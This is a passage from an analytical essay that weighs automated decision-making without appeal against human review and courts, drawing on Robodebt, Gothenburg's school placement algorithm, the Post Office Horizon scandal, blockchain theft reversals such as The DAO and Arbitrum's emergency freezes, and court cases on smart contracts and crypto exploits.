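The city replied that the software had only supported decisions made by people. The court held that Kronblad had to prove otherwise and found her analysis of the placements insufficient. In Stewart's terms, she had a forum but lacked the evidence to use it, because she never received the code she had repeatedly requested. The court could have ordered the city to produce it but did not.

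In March 2021, while her case was before Sweden's highest administrative court, the city's own auditors confirmed much of what she had said. The program used straight-line distances, gave too little weight to parents' choices, and had the wrong addresses for some schools. Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the authority, which ignored them. The official who formally made the decisions had not seen them. Kronblad sent the auditors' report to the court, but it refused to hear her appeal and gave only a standard response.

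Kronblad wrote as a litigant who had lost, but the auditors had no such reason to criticise the city. Several hundred children stayed in the wrong schools until they finished lower secondary education. A journey 40 minutes longer each way would have added 720 hours of travel over three school years of 180 days each.

Kronblad proposes that when someone challenges an algorithmic decision, the authority should have to prove that its system is lawful. This seems fair when only the authority has the code. If Gothenburg's program had measured walking distances, the city could have quickly shown this. She also wants courts to be able to review the code itself instead of reviewing decisions one at a time. A ruling on the code could have helped Elsa, whose parents did not know they had anything to appeal.

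### When courts believe the computer

Britain's Post Office scandal shows that even a full court hearing may not correct an automated error. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, after bugs in its accounting software, Horizon, made it look as if money was missing. Ng reports that 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted between 2000 and 2014. Some went to prison, many went bankrupt, and at least four killed themselves.

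Unlike Ana, these defendants had a human judge who could reject the computer's version of events, but that was little help if the judge believed the computer. An unexplained shortfall at one branch looks like theft. A court trying one sub-postmaster would not necessarily hear about the shortfalls at hundreds of other branches, which together look more like a software fault. To use that pattern in her defence, she would have needed information from outside her own branch, as the parents in Gothenburg did.

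The scandal counts against the view that a human court is a sufficient safeguard, but it gives less support to removing the court. If the software's figures had been final, every sub-postmaster with a false shortfall would have been found guilty automatically, and no later court could have cleared them.

### Uncorrected and shared errors

None of these scandals shows that human decisions with appeals generally leave fewer people with a wrong result. A sufficiently accurate machine could do better without appeals. Suppose a government makes a million decisions a year, human officials get 10 per cent wrong, and appeals correct 30 per cent of those errors. That leaves 70,000 wrong decisions. A machine that gets 5 per cent wrong would leave 50,000, even if nobody could appeal.

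But the machine's errors are not independent of one another. Suppose a fault like Robodebt's averaging raises its error rate to 50 per cent in one year out of twenty. The machine makes 500,000 errors in that year, and its expected yearly total is 0.95 × 50,000 + 0.05 × 500,000 = 72,500, slightly more than the humans leave. The two totals are equal if a bad year comes about once every 22 or 23 years.

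Allowing appeals against the machine's decisions makes more difference than replacing the machine with people. The table assumes that appeals never overturn a correct decision. The last row also assumes that appeals reveal the fault and that somebody repairs the program after six months.

| Wrong decisions left standing | Ordinary year | Bad year | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with appeals | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
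| Machine, no appeals | 50,000 | 500,000 | 72,500 |
| Machine, with appeals | 35,000 | 350,000 | 50,750 |
| Machine, with appeals and a repair | 35,000 | 192,500 | 42,875 |

The figure for a machine without appeals is favorable to the machine because it counts the fault for only one year. Robodebt's fault lasted for years even though people could complain and officials could have fixed it. If nobody had the authority to change the program, a fault that appeared at the start of the tenth year would continue until the end of the twentieth. Over the twenty years, the machine would make 5.95 million errors, an average of 297,500 a year.

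The table also understates human error, because it leaves out the mistakes that officials all make when they follow the same bad instruction. In 2015, before the online system was ready, the department tested a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff also relied on the employers' totals when people did not respond. If human officials also had one year in twenty with a 50 per cent error rate, and appeals still corrected 30 per cent of the errors, they would leave an average of 84,000 errors a year, which is once again more than the machine would leave without appeals.

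So the comparison depends on whether people are less likely than machines to share faults, or quicker to notice them. People tend to spread a fault more slowly. The department's staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, whereas Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. Staff who deal with claimants may also realise that an instruction is producing absurd results, though their managers may not listen.

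Nobody knows how often automated systems have bad years because, as Calo and Citron acknowledged, lawsuits reveal only some failures. The figure of one year in twenty is invented, and the real one could easily be high or low enough to reverse the ranking.

### Whether to blame the software or the officials

A defender of rule by protocol can argue that the fault in these cases lay with people. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the government would not change how it assessed income. When newspapers reported that debts were wrong, ministers attacked the critics. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. On this reading,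 Robodebt happened because officials ignored a fixed rule, as Szabo's admirers would expect.

Existing safeguards also did less than their supporters might hope. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in April 2017 that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available. Department employees had contributed heavily to the report, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. This weak check may have been worse than none, as Green warned about human oversight.

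However, writing the law directly into code would not have prevented the central mistake. The law based benefits on fortnightly earnings, while the tax office held totals for longer periods. A programmer would have had to decide what to do when fortnightly figures were missing, and could have chosen averaging, which worked like the "otherwise" clause in Ana and Ben's contract. If the department had put averaging into code that nobody could change, Mia would owe A$5,525 permanently.

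Gothenburg's mistake came partly from distrust of administrators' discretion. The school authority only spot-checked the placements before sending them out, and according to the auditors, it worried that administrators might be tempted to alter individual decisions. Defenders of rule by protocol share this worry, and it is reasonable. But an administrator who read the placements might have noticed that children who lived within sight of one school had been assigned to another across the river.

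Lawsuits in Australia and Michigan were slow, but they forced the authorities to change their practices and led to refunds and compensation. In Gothenburg, where no court examined the algorithm, most of the errors went uncorrected even after auditors had confirmed them. Three cases from different legal systems can't prove that the courts explain the different outcomes, but in all three, no other body got most of the people affected their money or school place back.

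Holding officials responsible was harder. By June 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations over Robodebt, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but later investigated them and heard 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises that secrecy. People who want someone held accountable for a decision would find this process disappointing, though a program could not have been held accountable at all.

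The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain in plain language how each system works. It also called on agencies to release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and suggested a body with the power to audit automated systems. An outside expert who had the averaging rules could have worked out Mia's false debt without waiting for her to appeal.

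Other recommendations dealt with what happens after someone wins. Senior officials would be told about tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions, and the tribunal's successor would publish significant first-level decisions on social security. A department could still cancel one person's debt and keep charging everyone else, but the next claimant's lawyer could cite the ruling.

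## Whether blockchains without appeal have stayed that way

Blockchains come closer to rule by protocol than the software in Australia, Michigan and Gothenburg did, because nobody is supposed to be able to cancel a payment once the network has recorded it. A few times, though, many of a blockchain's users have thought that its code produced an intolerable result. Their responses are the best available evidence on whether a community that has given up appeals will keep to that decision.

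### The DAO

The attack on The DAO on 17 June 2016 exploited two steps in the wrong order. When an investor asked to leave, the contract sent her share of the money and only then reduced her balance to zero. The attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance was reduced, so the contract paid again. Someone entitled to 100 units who was paid thirty times this way would have taken 3,000.

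The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether (ETH) into a copy of The DAO from which nobody could withdraw for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response. Developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction involving the stolen ether, but they dropped the plan when researchers found that it would expose the network to a different attack. They then wrote the fork, which moved the money into a new contract that only paid refunds.

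No rule specified who could decide this. People voted on a website, with each vote weighted by the ether the voter held. About 87 per cent of the weighted vote favoured the fork, but the voters held less than 6 per cent of the total supply. Developers made the fork the default in the main software, and everyone who ran that software then chose whether to accept it. In a published letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the code entitled him to the money and threatened to sue anyone who took it back. Nobody could verify his identity or had a duty to answer him.

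The fork was an appeal in a loose sense, since people reconsidered what the program had done and reversed it. But they had no stated test for when a result was bad enough to reverse, and they issued no ruling that someone who lost 100 ether to a similar bug the next month could cite. The DAO's investors had put in about 14 per cent of all ether, which presumably made their loss harder to ignore.

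The attacker kept the coins on Ethereum Classic, where a minority left the old record unchanged. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both chains and could sell those on the chain they disapproved of, which made leaving easier than it usually is.

Ethereum Classic refused to reverse a theft, but its record still was not permanent. Three times in August 2020, attackers with more computing power than the honest miners rewrote thousands of recent blocks. Rewriting blocks lets an attacker pay an exchange, withdraw something else in return and then erase the payment. The attackers reversed transactions without a judge or due process, as Arvicco had worried people would.

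### Parity's frozen wallets

Ethereum's users faced a similar choice in November 2017 and decided the other way. Parity Technologies, a software company, offered wallets that required several people to approve a payment. Each wallet held its own money but, to save on fees, relied on a shared contract for its instructions. Parity had left that contract without an owner. A user calling himself devops199 made himself the owner and then, apparently by accident, ran its self-destruct command.

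Almost 600 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time, lost the instructions for paying money out. The owners still had their secret keys but could no longer use them to withdraw the money.

In April 2018, a Parity employee proposed a fork that would put working code back where the shared contract had been. The fork would have taken nothing from anyone, because no thief or later buyer held the ether. In that respect, Parity's customers had a better case than The DAO's investors, whose refund came at the attacker's expense. Opponents replied that Parity had been careless, that a rescue would encourage other developers to be careless, and that a second exception would make a third harder to refuse. In a vote weighted by ether, 55 per cent opposed the fork and 39 per cent supported it. The vote was not binding, but the developers never adopted the proposal.

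Arvicco had predicted that after The DAO, rescue would depend on whom the victims knew. Parity counts against that prediction, because its co-founder Gavin Wood had also co-founded Ethereum, and a foundation he led owned more than half of the ether that stayed frozen. Two other factors may have mattered more, though neither has much to do with who deserved help. The loss was only about half of 1 per cent of all ether, and there was no deadline. The DAO's attacker was about to get the money, whereas Parity's customers would lose nothing more by waiting another year.

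Ethereum's users have not forked the chain again to reverse a theft. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The loss was about 27 times The DAO's in dollar value, and some people asked for a reversal. Developers explained that stolen ether now spreads quickly through other services, so undoing the theft would also undo payments between uninvolved people. Bitcoin's users have been at least as unwilling to reverse thefts. When thieves took 7,000 bitcoin from the exchange Binance in 2019, its chief executive talked about asking miners to reverse the theft but dropped the idea within hours.

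The two largest blockchains have generally let thefts stand, with one famous exception. But many people now use newer networks built on top of Ethereum, and some of these give a small group the power to intervene.

### Moving money without the key

Arbitrum is one of these networks. It processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on contracts there for its security. Owners of its token, ARB, form the Arbitrum DAO. They can vote on changes or choose delegates to vote for them, and they elect a Security Council of twelve members. In an emergency, the council can change the network's software immediately if nine members sign.

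On 18 April 2026, attackers exploited a bridge used by KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. A bridge moves tokens between blockchains by destroying them on one and releasing the same number on another. The attackers got it to release 116,500 rsETH on Ethereum without destroying any elsewhere. They deposited most of these tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed more than 80,000 ether against them. This left Aave with collateral that was not fully backed.

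About 30,766 ETH of the proceeds, worth $71 million, was in an account on Arbitrum. On the night of 20 April, New York time, the Security Council took it. Spending from an account normally requires a signature made with its secret key, which the council did not have. But Arbitrum also accepts instructions from Ethereum, through a contract there called the Inbox, and it relies on the Inbox to identify the sender correctly. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes what its members did:

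1. They replaced the Inbox with a version that could send an instruction in the name of any account.
2. They used it to send an instruction in the attackers' name, transferring the ETH to a holding address.
3. They put the original Inbox back.

All three steps took place in a single transaction, so nobody else could use the Inbox while it was altered. Getting the ETH out again would require much the same operation, and the council left it to the token holders to decide whether to do that.

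It could not realistically have consulted them first, because the attackers would have seen the proposal on the public forum and moved the money the same day. The required vote takes about 49 days: a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary vote, three days' notice, fourteen days of binding voting, and eighteen days of waiting periods and message processing.

The need for speed explains why a small group had to act, but not how that group should decide whose money to take. Arbitrum said that law enforcement had given the council information about the attackers' identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Griff Green, a council member quoted in Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026), described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". The rules require nine votes, so the nine in favour do not show whether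 the other three members objected, though Bitcoinist takes the count as a sign of how divided the council was.

Many people who discussed the freeze on Arbitrum's forum supported it but were uneasy. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any account, and that nothing limits this power to thefts. Others asked who may request a freeze and what counts as an emergency, since the council had published no criteria. The attack had not involved any flaw in Arbitrum itself, so the freeze would have surprised anyone who thought the emergency power existed to protect the network's own software.

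### Deciding where the money should go

On 25 April, five organisations asked the token holders to release the ETH to a fund that would restore the backing of rsETH. They disclosed in their proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues, 2026), that the attack had affected them and that the release would benefit the recovery effort.

Some delegates wanted Arbitrum's own users repaid first, because Arbitrum's council had saved the money. Others thought stolen money should help all the victims equally. Aave Labs replied that donors had pledged enough to repay everyone, so no ranking was needed. Its only change after hearing from the delegates was to require three out of four signatures to spend from the fund, up from two out of three.

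Meanwhile, borrowers on Aave were paying interest on positions they could not close, and several people asked for a faster process. One Security Council member, writing as a delegate, said he would strongly oppose using the emergency power again to release the ETH. He thought slow repayment was not a security emergency, so using the power would appear to violate Arbitrum's constitution and set a very bad precedent. This is modest evidence that the council's rules restrain its members, since breaking them would have been popular.

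Under the proposal, Aave Labs would also pay, without limit, any legal costs and damages that arose from the freeze or the release for council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that developed the network. An American judge who froze the money would be immune from a suit for damages, as the Nevada case showed. Council members lack that immunity, so their caution is understandable. But the promise took effect only if the token holders voted for the release. A judge would have to withdraw from a case if a litigant offered to cover the judge's legal bills on condition that the litigant won.

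Delegates were less well protected, and several complained. If someone sued them over their votes, they would have to claim on the Foundation's insurance, and Aave Labs would reimburse the Foundation only for what the insurance paid. A delegate with no personal stake in the recovery could reasonably have abstained, which would have left more of the decision to people with a stake in it.

### The creditors' claim

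While the preliminary vote was under way, another group claimed the same ETH. It included Han Kim and Yong Kim, relatives of a South Korean minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. An American court awarded them $330 million against North Korea in 2015, DL News reports. Together with two other groups who had won cases against North Korea, they held judgments worth about $877 million before interest, of which the frozen ETH would have covered 8 per cent.

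LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, had publicly blamed North Korea for the attack. The creditors argued that North Korea therefore had an interest in the ETH. On 1 May their lawyers served a restraining notice that forbade Arbitrum DAO to transfer it, under threat of contempt of court. One of the lawyers, Charles Gerstein, posted the full text on Arbitrum's forum (*[Constitutional] AIP*).

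A delegate replied to him there that theft does not make the thief an owner, so the ETH still belonged to the people who had lost it. If "code is law" meant anything, he added, it counted against the attackers, because they had violated the protocol's "intended function". This reverses the slogan by appealing to what the code's authors wanted it to do, which somebody has to interpret the code to know. O'Hara was referring to what the code actually did when he said that The DAO's code permitted the attack. Fuller likewise appealed to purpose when he asked what a ban on vehicles was for.

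Aave's American company made the argument about theft in court and added that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). This was a little uncomfortable, because LayerZero and Aave Labs were both among the organisations asking for the money. The token holders went ahead with the preliminary vote, and 90.96 per cent supported the release (The Block, *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, 2026).

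Judge Margaret Garnett heard both sides on 6 May. Two days later she allowed the token holders to vote on sending the ETH to Aave's American company, and ruled that nobody who took part would violate the notice. But the restraint would still apply to the ETH after the transfer, so the company could not spend or distribute it without the court's permission. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* notes that she reserved every other question.

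The five organisations rewrote their proposal to match. L2BEAT, a group that monitors networks like Arbitrum, voted for the new version and denied that the court had compelled the DAO to do anything (*[Constitutional] AIP*). Strictly speaking, it was right, because the judge had given permission, not an order. But the new proposal said that the court's order "forces a modification". It sent the ETH to one company under a judge's control, whereas the token holders had wanted it to go to a fund with four independent signatories.

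On 13 May the judge asked for further argument on several legal questions and postponed the next hearing (OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026)). It is unclear whether she has since decided who is entitled to the ETH, or whether any of it has reached Kelp's users. Under the amended proposal, the recovery effort was expected to borrow replacement funds in the meantime.

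The freeze made the creditors' claim possible. While the attackers held the only key, they would have ignored a restraining notice. Once the token holders could move the ETH, a court could restrain them. Unlike the supposed attacker in 2016, the creditors then had a decision-maker who was required to consider their argument. It was a federal judge, because Arbitrum's only procedure for deciding between rival claims was a vote.

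### The second freeze

The council used the same method six months later. In October 2026, thieves stole funds from Binance and held some of them on Arbitrum. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October, the council moved 8,426 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB to a holding address.

Binance asked for the assets back on 5 November, saying it was covering its customers' losses itself. Its proposal shows that people had learned from the Kelp case. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, Binance agreed that nobody would deliver the assets while a court order prevented it, and that it would surrender them if a court found they belonged to someone else. An Abu Dhabi court issued an injunction on 18 November, while the token holders were still considering the request. Binance also promised to cover the legal costs of the council, the Foundation and Offchain Labs, again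 without limit.

By 2 December, token holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, more than the 150 million needed for a valid vote (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026)). Voting was due to end two days later, and any transfer would take at least another 18 days.

ARB tokens carry votes, and the stolen ARB alone amounted to almost half of the 150 million threshold. If the council had left it where it was, the thieves could in principle have voted on whether to return Binance's money.

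| Case | Who decided | Procedure | Whether the losing side had a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Developers, then everyone who ran the software | Informal vote, then a choice between two versions | An unverified letter that nobody had to answer |
| Parity, 2017–18 | Developers, by not adopting a fork | Public debate and an informal vote | Victims could argue, but nobody had to give reasons |
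| Arbitrum and Kelp, 2026 | Nine council members, then token holders within limits set by a judge | Emergency freeze, then a vote on release | The attackers had none before the freeze; the creditors had one in court |
| Arbitrum and Binance, 2026 | The council, then token holders | The same, with conditions about court orders | None for the thieves before the freeze; courts remained open to rival claimants |

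### Exceptions and who declares them

A comparison with emergency government helps explain what changed between the first and last rows. In *Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018), the philosopher Wessel Reijers and colleagues relate blockchains to a debate between the jurists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen described a legal system as a hierarchy of rules in which each rule gets its authority from a higher one. Reijers and colleagues think a blockchain governed entirely by its own code resembles such a system, because even the procedure for changing the rules is a rule that the software applies.

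Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, thought a system governed only by rules must fail in an emergency, because nobody can write down in advance what every emergency will require. Somebody then has to suspend the rules, and whoever can do so really holds power. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote. Reijers and colleagues use The DAO as their main example. Its rules provided no way to respond to the attack, so the decision fell to people outside those rules who had private interests and held no public office.

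That describes 2016 well. The fork's supporters decided that there was an emergency and what to do about it, and nothing in Ethereum's rules had given them that power. It fits Arbitrum less well because, before anybody attacked Kelp, Arbitrum's constitution had already created the emergency power, named who could use it and required nine signatures. Schmitt distinguished a dictator who defends an existing constitution from one who replaces it. The Roman republic appointed dictators of the first kind to deal with a particular danger, for no more than six months. Arbitrum's council is more like those dictators, though it holds its emergency power all the time.

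This history can be interpreted in two ways. One is that people who abolish appeals bring them back once they dislike a result enough, and the replacement is worse than a court because they improvise it under pressure. The other is that Arbitrum has found a workable form of appeal that preserves most of what people want from a blockchain, since an elected body can stop a theft within days but cannot choose who gets the money.

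The decision to freeze supports the first interpretation. Arbitrum's constitution let the council act in a security emergency, but users could not have learned from it that the council would take money from people who had robbed a different organisation. Nine people decided that after the theft and also judged whether the evidence was good enough. Later events support the second interpretation. The council gave up control of the money, its members argued in public about the limits of their power, and the second release proposal was better prepared for a court dispute than the first. Parity's customers had no such body to turn to, and they did not get their money back or a refusal with reasons.

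Hardly anyone doubted that there had been a theft in either Arbitrum case, which made both easy in one respect. Suppose instead that the council mistakenly freezes 3 ETH belonging to a woman who innocently sold something to the thieves. To get a binding vote, she would need the support of delegates with at least a million ARB, as 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) explains. Voters with at least 150 million ARB would then have to take part in a vote over less than $5,000. Aave Labs and Binance could organise that, but she almost certainly couldn't. She could sue, but she would first have to work out whom to sue and where. Although Arbitrum's procedure is a reasonable way to decide what to do with a large sum after a famous theft, it is a poor way to correct an error in one person's case.

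Delegates have suggested remedies such as publishing the conditions for a freeze and requiring a report after each freeze. Those would help with the decision to freeze but not with the woman's problem, which is that the ETH stays frozen unless the token holders act. Arbitrum could reverse that default for small amounts by letting a freeze lapse after 60 days unless the council showed an independent reviewer why it should continue. Thieves would get some money back whenever the council missed the deadline or lacked proof. Courts take a similar risk when they release a suspect because the prosecution isn't ready.

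## How state courts treat the claim that code is law

A judge could deal with the Kelp money because Arbitrum's token holders were able to move it. Often no such group can move the money, and a person who relies on "code is law" can lose in court and still keep what he took. Whether a court will treat the code's result as lawful is therefore a separate question from whether it can change a result that it rejects.

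Courts do not need new law to hear disputes over smart contracts. *Freedom to (Smart) Contract* (Sillanpää, 2020) describes how a smart contract can meet the usual tests for a contract. Whoever puts the code on a blockchain makes an offer, and a user who sends money to it accepts. If there is also a written agreement, the court has to decide which version prevails. If the code is the whole agreement, a programmer can testify about what it does, and the court can then apply ordinary contract law.

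### A sale at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades, made by two programs, that no sensible person would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program did nearly all the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with.

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program. It could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers.
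2. By 19 April, very few offers to trade ether for bitcoin were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. A trading firm called B2C2 had a program that based its prices on other traders' offers. With too few offers to read, it used a fallback price that its programmer had chosen, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04.
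4. The programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term on Quoine's website that made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine had also posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract.

Quoine's main remaining argument was mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But these trades were made by programs, which can't know anything, and the people on both sides only learned of them afterwards. The four judges in the majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept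 his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

The majority decided that Boonen did not, and B2C2 won. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect his company if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice and never thought in detail about when anybody might pay it. The majority also doubted that the customers had made the right kind of mistake, since they were wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

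Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what the programs were doing. Boonen's reaction was clear from an email he sent at 6.15 the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the law should let a court reverse trades that everyone would at once recognise as errors, provided nobody else had come to rely on them.

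Suppose two firms both use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin. One chose it to keep its program running, and the other chose it hoping that somebody's software would fail. Under the majority's test, the first firm keeps the 3,093 bitcoin and the second may have to give them back, whereas under Mance's test both firms give them back.

The majority's ruling makes trades more certain. Both sides had chosen a system in which nobody would review a trade before it happened, and the majority saw no principled reason to add a review afterwards. Mance replied that people could also protect themselves against fraud or duress by writing better contracts, yet courts still help those who didn't. His test seems fairer in this case, where B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. It would be harder to apply to a price three times the market rate, which might result from an error or from a bad day in the market.

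The court let the code's result stand, but it did not accept that code is law. Although the terms described the trades as irreversible, all the judges asked what the parties had agreed and whether a mistake undid that agreement. The majority's test would do little to help the person who attacked The DAO, since he wrote his program specifically to exploit another person's mistake.

The majority's test fits fixed code better than learned models. The majority stressed that B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so they could trace the price back to the man who chose it. If a learned model had arrived at 10 bitcoin by itself, there might have been no such person. Mance's test would work the same way in both cases, because it does not depend on what the programmer was thinking.

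By the time of the trial, the price of bitcoin had risen so much that the judge thought ordering Quoine to hand the coins over to B2C2 would be too harsh, and left B2C2 to claim damages instead. A court can make this sort of choice when a company keeps the accounts, but a program that has already paid someone cannot adjust the outcome for hardship.

### Deceiving a program

American prosecutors have brought criminal cases against people who said they had only used a protocol as its code allowed. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform where people could trade and borrow cryptocurrency. He bought contracts whose value depended on the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, then pushed up that price and borrowed against his paper profits.

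A simplified example shows why this worked. Suppose a platform's program lends up to half the value of any tokens a user deposits. A man deposits a million tokens worth 4 cents each, which would let him borrow $20,000. He briefly pushes the price to 80 cents by buying more tokens elsewhere, and the program lends him $400,000. He takes the loan, lets the price collapse and never repays. The program has applied its lending rule correctly to a price he created.

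Eisenberg said publicly that he had used the protocol as designed and that this was legal. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million, kept the rest and faced no criminal complaint from them. The vote did not bind prosecutors, who charged him. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation.

In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because the case had too little connection with New York, a reason unrelated to code. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false statement or something equivalent, and he found too little evidence of one. Mango let anyone borrow automatically, and had no terms of service that forbade manipulation or required borrowers to repay.

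This ruling is the closest any of these cases comes to "code is law", but the judge held only that prosecutors had failed to prove one particular crime, not that the code made Eisenberg's conduct legal. If Mango had published rules forbidding users to manipulate prices, the same trades on the same code might have been fraud.

The case against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, raised the question of lying to software more directly. Some traders run bots that look for pending purchases on Ethereum, buy the same token just before them and sell it just afterwards at a higher price. In April 2023, the brothers lured such bots with bait transactions. An intermediary program was supposed to keep a proposed block's contents secret until the participant adding it had committed to it with a digital signature. According to prosecutors, the brothers sent a signature they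 knew was invalid, which made the program reveal the bots' trades early. They then made about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds by rearranging the block so that the bots bought nearly worthless tokens from them.

Prosecutors called the signature a false representation, while the defence said the episode was a trading strategy that used predatory bots' own tactics against them and that no Ethereum rule forbade it. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

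The disagreement is understandable because the code can't settle whether sending a bad signature is deceptive. That depends on what people using the system reasonably took a signature to mean. If a signature only triggers the program's next step, sending a bad one is like trying an unusual key in a lock. But if other participants rely on it as a promise to publish a particular block, sending a bad one is much more like lying.

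Courts in other countries have sometimes been more sympathetic to people who exploit code. Byrne's *In DeFi, code is not law* describes a 2023 French ruling that excused the exploit of a protocol called Platypus Finance as the work of a "white-hat" hacker, meaning one who breaks into a system to help its owners. Byrne, a lawyer who welcomes blockchains, thinks code is one source of law among several. It is still subject to courts, but it affects what they decide, as trade customs do.

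Byrne's view of code as a kind of custom fits the evidence better than the claim that code is law. In *Quoine*, the way the programs worked determined whose knowledge the court considered, and in Eisenberg's case, the absence of rules on an automatic platform made deceit harder to prove. But a custom matters only once a judge decides to take notice of it, so Byrne's view doesn't support a protocol that removes the judge.

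### What an order can reach

A court that rejects a smart contract's result still has to find someone who can change it. Hinkes points out in *The Limits of Code Deference* that courts cannot compel code to obey an order and have to act through people. If nobody can alter the contract, an order to stop it may be impossible to carry out. If somebody can, the change may harm thousands of other users who had no notice of the case.

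*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* tested how far a government could act against code that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Many people deposit equal amounts into a shared pool, and each can later withdraw to a new address by proving they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change the central contracts. North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

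Six users of Tornado Cash sued over the Treasury's sanctions on it. The statute allowed the government to block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own or control them or exclude anyone else from using them. The judges noted that the sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from using the contracts. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

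The court interpreted one statute and did not hold that unchangeable code is beyond the law, so Congress could pass a statute that covered it. Even then, the government could only punish people for using the contracts, which would keep running. The ruling also did not protect the people involved. In August 2025, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it could not agree on two more serious charges.

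The theft from Binance in October 2026 led to the opposite kind of order, one against unidentified people. Binance announced on 18 November that a court in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own courts, had granted it a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion. According to the Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026), Justice William Stone issued it against the unknown thieves and allowed Binance to serve legal documents over the blockchain. One way to do that is to send a wallet a token that links to the documents, so that whoever controls the wallet can find them.

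The order came with a list of about 26,000 wallet addresses believed to hold stolen assets, which Binance's lawyers call a "living list" because it will change as the thieves move the money (ITWeb's *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*). Exchanges can check incoming payments against it. The court also made separate orders for the delivery of stolen assets and against named companies that held some of them. None of these 18 companies, which included Circle, the issuer of a token worth one dollar, was accused of wrongdoing, according to Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Grants Binance $6.5 Billion Worldwide Freezing Order*.

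None of this moves any money by itself. The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) points out that the issuer of a dollar token can block it, whereas no company can freeze ether. What a court can achieve therefore depends on where the thieves have put the money:

| Where the stolen money is | Who can act on an order | What a court can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| In dollar tokens | The company that issues them | Keep them blocked, or have the company return their value |
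| In an account at an exchange | The exchange | Stop withdrawals, or have the exchange return the money |
| In ether in the thief's own wallet | Only the thief | Punish him if anyone finds him, and warn others not to accept the ether |
| In a contract that nobody can change | Nobody, until the code pays someone | Restrain whoever receives the money |

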